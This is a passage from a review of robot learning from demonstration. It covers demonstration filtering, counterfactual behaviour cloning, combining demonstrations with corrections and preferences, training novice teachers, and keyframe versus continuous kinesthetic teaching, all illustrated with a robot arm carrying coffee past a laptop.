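Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can reduce the range of situations the policy learns from. They recommend filtering for the last stage of training, when reliability at one task matters most, but not for pretraining. Another option is to keep every demonstration and label its quality. Ai and colleagues' laundry-folding policy performed better when trained with these labels than without them.

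None of these filters is likely to detect the wrong height, because the demonstrations agree with one another, the actions are easy to predict, the cup arrives upright, and every teacher looks equally skilled. Deleting demonstrations can't fix the error, since none of the 20 shows the right height.

### Changing the recorded actions

Sagheb and Losey's counterfactual behaviour cloning keeps all the demonstrations but adjusts the recorded actions by up to a distance Δ during training, so the robot can learn an action that nobody demonstrated. Earlier methods give more weight to the most common behaviour, or to demonstrations from situations where people act consistently, but they can only select from the recorded actions.

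Suppose five people start from the same position and steer the cup away from the laptop at angles of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 30 degrees. With a Δ of 2 degrees, the first four angles can all become 10, but the fifth can only come down to 28. With a Δ of 20 degrees, all five can become 10. This is a good repair if the fifth person's hand slipped, but if they meant to give the laptop more room, it erases the clearest evidence of what they wanted.

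A large Δ can also merge choices that should stay separate. If half the teachers aim 25 cm to the left of the laptop's centre and half aim 25 cm to the right, the first point that both groups can reach as Δ grows is the centre. Sagheb and Losey intend the method for robots whose actions have relatively few dimensions and for teachers who share the same intent, which here would have to include which side to take.

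Demonstrations that fail outright can also be useful, though most of the filters above assume that someone has already removed them. In *Donut as I Do* (2011), Grollman and Billard proposed a way to learn from failures. They assume that people who fail are usually trying something close to the right movement. The robot follows the failed attempts where they agree and explores alternatives where they differ, while avoiding exact repeats. The name comes from the shape of the probabilities, which are low at the average failed movement and higher in a ring around it.

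Someone placing the cup on a small coaster might miss by a few centimetres each time, in different directions. Their attempts are similar while they carry the cup but differ at the end, so the robot would vary only the last part. The method needs a way to tell when an attempt works, and it is less useful when everyone makes the same mistake, because the shared mistake then looks like something to copy.

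Older work tried to do better than the teacher by ranking demonstrations. In T-REX (2019), Brown and colleagues trained a reward function to agree with a ranking from worst to best, then used reinforcement learning to look for behaviour that would score higher still. D-REX (2020) removed the need for a person to rank the demonstrations. It cloned them, added increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy, and assumed that noisier behaviour was worse. This works for shaky movements but not for the 15 cm height, because adding noise to a policy with the wrong height doesn't reveal the right one. Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of trial and error, which is slow and possibly dangerous with a person standing next to the arm.

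### Adding corrections and preferences

Corrections and preferences can supply what demonstrations lack. Mehta and Losey train a neural network to score movements using all three, without requiring the designer to list any features. The method assumes only that the person's demonstration is better than slightly altered versions of it, and the network learns from these comparisons in the same way as from the ordered positions in a feature trace. It also learns to score a correction above the part of the robot's path that it replaced, and to rank paths in the person's order of preference. The robot trains three such networks and can ask the person about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree. It then calculates a high-scoring path without trial and error.

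With demonstrations alone, this method would also learn the wrong height. It would rank versions of the path at 13 and 17 cm below the recorded one at 15 cm, so the network would learn that 15 cm is best. But when the robot carries the cup at that height by itself, the person can push it down from above. They can also choose a path at 5 cm over one at 15 cm. Each kind of feedback has its own errors, but choosing a path doesn't require touching the arm, so a hand that gets in the way of a demonstration doesn't affect the choice.

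Mehta and Losey first tested the method with simulated people teaching a Franka arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Every robot received six pieces of feedback. A mix of two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to significantly less regret than six pieces of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections were especially useful, partly because the robot could learn from each one before the next, while the demonstrations all came at the start. The simulated people knew exactly what they wanted and taught accordingly, so these tests don't show whether one kind of feedback can repair systematic errors in another.

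In the user study, 15 people from the Virginia Tech campus physically taught a real Franka arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep away from the person, and five taught it to scoop and pour. The combined method had significantly less regret than two of the three alternatives in every task, and less than all three when the robot had to keep away from the person. Participants also thought it learned the task better. Teaching and learning took about ten minutes, the same as for behaviour cloning, compared with more than 15 minutes for the other two alternatives.

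However, people didn't find the combined feedback significantly easier to give or significantly prefer giving several kinds. The alternatives also used different learning algorithms, so the study is better evidence for the method as a whole than for mixing feedback. With two of the alternatives, participants could correct part of the robot's movement instead of repeating the whole task, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far off that they chose to keep demonstrating, which suggests why the order of feedback matters.

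### Tests with people guiding the arm

Most of the evidence from untrained people guiding an arm by hand is about measuring demonstrations. Both studies by Sakr and colleagues used kinesthetic teaching, with a mix of beginners and people who had worked with robots. The two button-pressing experiments have the same ethics approval and nearly identical procedures, so they may share some participants. Mehta and Losey also had people guide the arm, but they recruited from the campus community without selecting for inexperience.

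The evidence that filtering improves a policy comes mainly from remotely controlled robots. The closest test to a beginner guiding a robot arm by hand is probably the one by Hejna and colleagues, because novices taught the ALOHA robot by moving arms with their hands. But they moved a separate pair of robot arms, so their own arms weren't pushing the robot or blocking its camera.

The network that Chen and colleagues use to predict success takes only the position of the robot's own body as input. In hand-guided demonstrations, that includes wherever the person happened to leave the robot's elbow. If the robot fails a few times with its elbow high, but for an unrelated reason, the filter could remove good demonstrations just because the teacher also held the elbow high.

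## Can people be helped to give better demonstrations?

Filters can only work with the demonstrations people recorded. If everyone's hand hits the table while the cup is still 15 cm above it, it would be easier to tell them before they start to hold the gripper from above. People also improve without help, as the repeated sessions with Pepper showed, so a fair test of training compares it with the same amount of practice without training.

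### Alone with the instructions

Cakmak and Takayama (2014), in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, left 30 people aged 19 to 70 alone with a two-armed PR2 robot. The participants programmed it by moving its arms and giving spoken commands such as "save pose". Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a step-by-step written tutorial, and another ten had a video lasting 3 minutes 36 seconds.

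The video worked best. More people in the video group succeeded at each of the four tasks, and they programmed the first one significantly faster than people with only the manual. One person with the video called the experimenter for help, compared with four with the tutorial and eight with only the manual. The video and tutorial groups spent about the same time on their materials, but all ten people in the video group watched the whole video, while only two people finished the tutorial.

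The last task, folding a towel, tested whether people could use what they had learned in a new setting. The video group again had the most successes. But the PR2 only moved through the poses people had saved, so the study shows that people learned to operate the system but doesn't show that a robot would learn more from their demonstrations. Cakmak and Takayama caution that the video's effect might be superficial and that trial and error still mattered.

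### Practising with the arm

Moving a heavy arm well is a physical skill, so a video that explains commands may not be enough to teach it. *Training Human Teacher to Improve Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sakr, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study on training people for kinesthetic teaching. In *Train to Train*, Freeman describes nine novices who learned a moderately complex movement by trial and error, by watching an expert, or by passively following an expert's motion. Those who followed the expert's motion did better on path length and moved more like the expert.

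With nine people split between three methods, one unusually capable person could account for the difference. The measurements also covered only people's movements in the task they had trained on, so they don't show whether the skill carried over to another task or whether a robot learned more.

Ajaykumar, Hager and Huang (2023), in *Curricula for teaching end-users to kinesthetically program collaborative robots*, tested a more structured course. In a first session of about an hour, one group moved each joint of a UR5 arm to its limits, gripped everyday objects and watched a short video about planning. The other group spent that session building a tower of toy blocks with the arm. In a second session, everyone programmed the arm to fit blocks through slots, pour screws, hang up a towel and put lids on coffee cups.

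The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, including on pouring and hanging, which went well beyond what either group had practised. This doesn't prove that the course was useless. But without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the course with improvements that came from an hour of handling the arm. The study tested the programs people made rather than robot learning.

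### Choosing where to demonstrate

Other training leaves the movement alone and teaches people which examples the robot needs. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, had 24 novices teach a robot arm to follow a path through a flat maze from any of 56 starting points. After each demonstration in training, the system tested the robot from every starting point and gave each one a score:

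p = w₁·(distance from the goal) + w₂·(collisions) + w₃·(points outside the workspace)

It calculated an entropy, −Σ p·log p, from these scores, and an augmented-reality headset showed the teacher where the entropy was highest. For a single score, −p·log p peaks at about p = 0.37 and falls to zero at p = 1, so the worst failures stand out only if the weights keep p fairly low.

Participants first gave as many demonstrations as they thought the robot needed. They then had three guided trials, repeated the task without guidance, and taught the robot a reversed version of the maze. The median number of demonstrations fell from 6 or 7 to 4, because people learned to start from the corners of the zone instead of filling it with a grid. With fewer demonstrations, the robot could handle about as many starting points as before.

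Sakr and colleagues report that efficiency improved by 140% to 164% on the original maze and by 146% to 198% on the reversed one, depending on how the headset displayed the entropy. If coverage stays the same, cutting the number of demonstrations from 6 or 7 to 4 raises efficiency by only 50% to 75%. The reported percentages may therefore be ratios of the new efficiency to the old, like those in Sena and Howard's maze study.

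The skill carried over to the reversed maze, but that maze had only 32 end points to cover, and no comparison group practised without guidance. Participants also steered the arm with a joystick, so the result concerns where to demonstrate, not how to hold an arm. In a longer version of the paper, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that choosing good places to demonstrate doesn't make up for poor movements. One participant covered every starting point with three demonstrations, while another covered 43% with six poor ones.

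Eight of the 24 people thought they had performed worse after training. One had gone from 16 demonstrations to four and wasn't sure that four were enough. Untrained teachers in Sena and Howard's maze usually stopped too soon rather than giving too many demonstrations, so a general rule to give more or fewer wouldn't have helped both groups.

### Dividing a task into reusable steps

A robot can set a table for any number of guests if it has learned to put down a plate, a fork and a cup as separate steps, but not if it learned to set the table for two as one long movement. Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability*, studied whether people could learn to divide tasks into separate steps.

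At Georgia Tech, 28 people spent three hours guiding a JACO arm through tasks in five settings. They practised by touching blocks, then packed boxes, set tables, mixed soil and dispensed medicine, in varying orders. They recorded three demonstrations of each step and combined the steps into a "recipe". After each of these last four settings, they watched a video showing how an expert divided up the task.

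With each new setting, people divided the tasks into more useful steps (p < 0.001), taught faster (p < 0.001) and recorded fewer redundant steps (p = 0.046), so the skill carried over to settings where they hadn't yet seen the expert's answer. But everyone watched the videos, so the study can't separate their effect from that of practice. The researchers scored only the recorded steps, and participants never saw what the robot had learned.

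### Training judged by the robot's success

*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that training people can improve what the robot learns. The study began with simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. When the path, grip angle and timing were consistent, the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at grasping an object and 62.5% at inserting a peg. Varying just one of the three cut success to 12.5% or less.

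The researchers then trained ten novices to be consistent in these ways. Participants moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips lined up with a virtual gripper. During 90 practice demonstrations of lifting a prism, a headset showed them a tube to stay inside, the right angle for the grip and a speed limit. Another ten people did the same practice without these cues. A third group of ten received live warnings about problems such as collisions and excessive speed, both in practice and in the final recorded demonstrations.

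For each test, every participant recorded new demonstrations, 30 for most tasks. The researchers trained a new policy on them and ran it on a real Franka arm.

| Task | Trained with cues | Practised without cues | Live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism, before training | 14% | 17% | Not reported |
| Prism, after training | 75% | 15% | 20% |
| Cube | 91% | 25% | 27% |
| Two objects, in order | 55% | 0% | 0% |
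| Obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% | Not tested |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% | Not tested |

The trained group recorded all these demonstrations without cues, so they had learned something they could use unaided, including on new objects. Practice alone made no difference to the prism results, perhaps because people got no information from it about what was hard for the robot to learn.

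Training for consistency still allowed different paths. In the obstacle task, people taught the robot to pass on both sides, and the trained group's policies were more successful on each side. But all these results come from one kind of policy. Participants also didn't have to move a robot's weight or control its elbow, so people guiding a real arm may find it harder to follow the same cues.

Earlier studies found gains in simpler skills. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports up to 66.5% less error in what a simple robot learned, in experiments with 32 novices. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) used eight demonstrations per skill and reports that robot learning improved by 89% on the skill people trained on and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen.

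### Keyframes and continuous recordings

A robot's interface can also make some mistakes impossible to record. In kinesthetic teaching, the robot usually records the whole movement. With keyframes, the person moves the arm through a series of poses and tells the robot to save each one. The robot does not record the movement between poses, and later connects the saved poses with a smooth path.

If someone stops halfway across the table to change their grip on the robot's arm, a continuous recording includes the stop, but keyframes leave it out. Keyframes also leave out the detour around the laptop unless the person saves a pose beside it. If the person saves only one pose before the laptop and one after it, the robot may carry the coffee straight over the laptop.

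*Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2012) compared trajectory and keyframe demonstrations from 34 students with no experience of robotics or machine learning. The students guided one arm of a humanoid robot called Simon through tasks such as inserting a block into a hole and closing a box. After each demonstration, they could watch the robot try the task before deciding whether to give another.

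| How people taught | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes they could edit | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Editing a supplied movement that was slightly wrong | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Only 22 people used the two editing methods, and they used them after the other methods, so some of the improvement probably came from experience. Still, editing a nearly correct movement produced the fewest failures. This suggests giving beginners a rough version of the coffee task to fix instead of making them start with nothing.

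When people taught the robot by saving keyframes, the poses it should move through, they often forgot the ones that would take the arm around an obstacle, and noticed only when the robot hit it. Keyframes also don't record timing. The robot moved between poses at a fixed average speed, so some people tried to slow it down by saving many poses close together. Someone teaching it to carry a full cup would have to do the same.

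Continuous recording keeps the detour and the speed, but also every wobble. People practiced more before using it. They barely moved the arm in four practice sessions before continuous recording, compared with 17 before keyframe teaching. The extra practice may explain part of continuous recording's higher success rate. For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts preferred the keyframe versions on average, though the difference was significant on only one of three ratings.

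Akgun and colleagues propose combining the formats. The person says "go here" to save a pose, and "like this" and "that's it" to start and end a continuous recording. In the coffee example, a teacher could save poses for the simple parts and record the movement past the laptop. The combined format worked for scooping and pouring in a pilot with three people.

### Teaching one segment at a time

In a long task, a mistake near the end can force the teacher to repeat everything that went well. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets people divide a task into segments while teaching it. If the first three segments work, the robot can carry them out by itself and then stop so that the person can take hold of the arm and teach the fourth again.

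They tested this with 16 people, nine of whom had never interacted with a robot and six of whom were familiar with robot arms. The robot had to lift a milk carton out of a box from above, put it on a table, grip it again from the side and place it on a shelf. Each person taught the task both in segments and in one go, with one initial demonstration and later corrections. The robot could not see the objects, so it relied on them being in the same places as during the demonstration.

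Ten people did better with segments, five did better in one go, and one did equally well both ways. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 15 people would happen about 30% of the time. The difference in average scores wasn't significant either (p = 0.98), so the study doesn't establish that segments lead to better results.

The researchers' list of teaching errors is useful because it connects each one to what happens when the robot repeats the task.

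| What the teacher does | What happens when the robot repeats it |
|---|---|
| Knocks the object over or moves it by hand | The object isn't where the robot expects it |
| Lets the object shift in the gripper | The robot no longer has the object's exact position |
| Moves close to other objects | The robot may touch them |
| Touches other objects | The robot may push them |
| Moves the arm while the gripper opens or closes | The grip is unreliable |
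| Moves back and forth | The movement isn't smooth |
| Reaches a joint's limit | The movement isn't smooth |
| Holds the object at an angle when placing it | The robot places it unreliably |
| Grips the object at an angle or pushes it | The robot picks it up unreliably |
| Skips the second grip and goes straight to the shelf | The teaching fails |
| Puts the object at the edge of the arm's reach | The robot can't continue |

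Errors occurred in 76% of attempts to teach in one go and 54.5% of attempts to teach in segments. Teachers touched other objects in 18.6% of the one-go attempts and 9.1% of the segmented ones, and passed too close to them in 14.0% and 3.0%. But people who taught in segments reached the joint limits more often. Ajanović and colleagues suggest that these people forgot how the arm had got into its current pose, which may have left it badly placed for the next movement.

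Segments also make corrections easier to place. A local correction would often have been enough when people taught in one go, but five participants said they had trouble knowing when to start or stop and kept correcting until the end of the task. Segments helped only if people ended them at meaningful points and remembered to use them later. Eight people preferred segments, six preferred teaching in one go, and two liked both. Teaching in one go was less physically demanding, but people felt more pressed for time.

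### Watching the robot try

Many of these methods rely on showing the teacher what the robot has learned. Wang, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Human-Robot Training and Cooperation with Augmented Reality*, point out that people often find it hard to judge whether a robot has understood a task. Watching the robot attempt the task gives them some evidence. Calinon and Billard (2007), in *What is the Teacher's Role in Robot Programming by Demonstration?*, describe a small humanoid that tried to lift a large foam die after each demonstration. At first it knocked the die over because its hands were too close together. The teacher saw this and moved the robot's shoulders and elbows during the next attempts, and by the sixth it could lift the die properly.

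The fault was easy to diagnose because it was visible and had an obvious physical cause. Faults in a learned objective are harder to diagnose, and in Merker and colleagues' study, people who only watched the robot's path often misidentified them. The earlier detour, which raises laptop clearance by 0.5 but lowers uprightness by 0.2, shows why. With an uprightness weight of 1, the robot goes around the laptop if the clearance weight is above 0.4. If it goes over the laptop, the teacher can't tell whether it gives clearance too little weight or uprightness too much. If it goes around, the teacher can't tell whether the clearance weight is 0.41 or 4. At 0.41, the robot would carry the coffee over the laptop again if the detour lowered uprightness slightly more.

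A teacher may also identify the fault correctly but fail to remove its cause. In Akgun and colleagues' experiment, participants gave more than one demonstration in 37 of the 68 cases where they used plain keyframes or continuous recordings, and only five of those 37 ended in full success. These cases were probably harder, since people who were satisfied after one demonstration stopped there. But the robot also kept learning from the earlier demonstrations, so if someone forgot the detour the first time and added it the second, the bad example was still in the data.

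The robot could instead show the person what to change. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) describes a display that compares the teacher's action with the correct one, using arrows to show direction and size. It appears after each demonstration, because earlier feedback could interrupt the person and later feedback might come after they had forgotten the details. The display is much easier to interpret than the robot's behavior, but it requires the correct action in advance, which isn't available when someone is teaching a robot how close their coffee may come to their laptop. Explanations that name a neglected feature avoid this problem, because they direct the person's attention without giving them the answer.

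### Does training defeat the purpose?

People guide robots by hand partly so that they don't have to learn robotics. This advantage shrinks if they need a course first. If an expert has to prepare a new course for every task, the expert might as well program the robot. Sakr and colleagues argue similarly in the augmented-reality study that experts can't teach every user how to program every task.

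Training can be short, and people may need it only once. A video of less than four minutes helped people operate a PR2, and three guided trials taught people to place their demonstrations better. The largest improvement in robot learning took 90 practice demonstrations, which would take half an hour at 20 seconds each. If the benefit carries over to other objects and lasts for two months, half an hour of practice is reasonable for someone who teaches a robot every week. It makes less sense for someone who wants to teach the robot only one thing, and it can't help a visitor who pushes the arm away once. None of these programmes taught people to push a robot that was already carrying out its own plan.

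How well training works also depends on who chose the target. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 study, experts set the path, grip and speed that participants practised. This is fine for lifting a prism, because everyone wants it lifted. But suppose an expert draws the tube for the coffee task so that it passes 40 cm from the laptop. A person who would prefer 20 cm learns to demonstrate 40 cm very consistently. The robot will learn that distance reliably, and a method that treats low variation as a sign of attention will infer that the person chose it.
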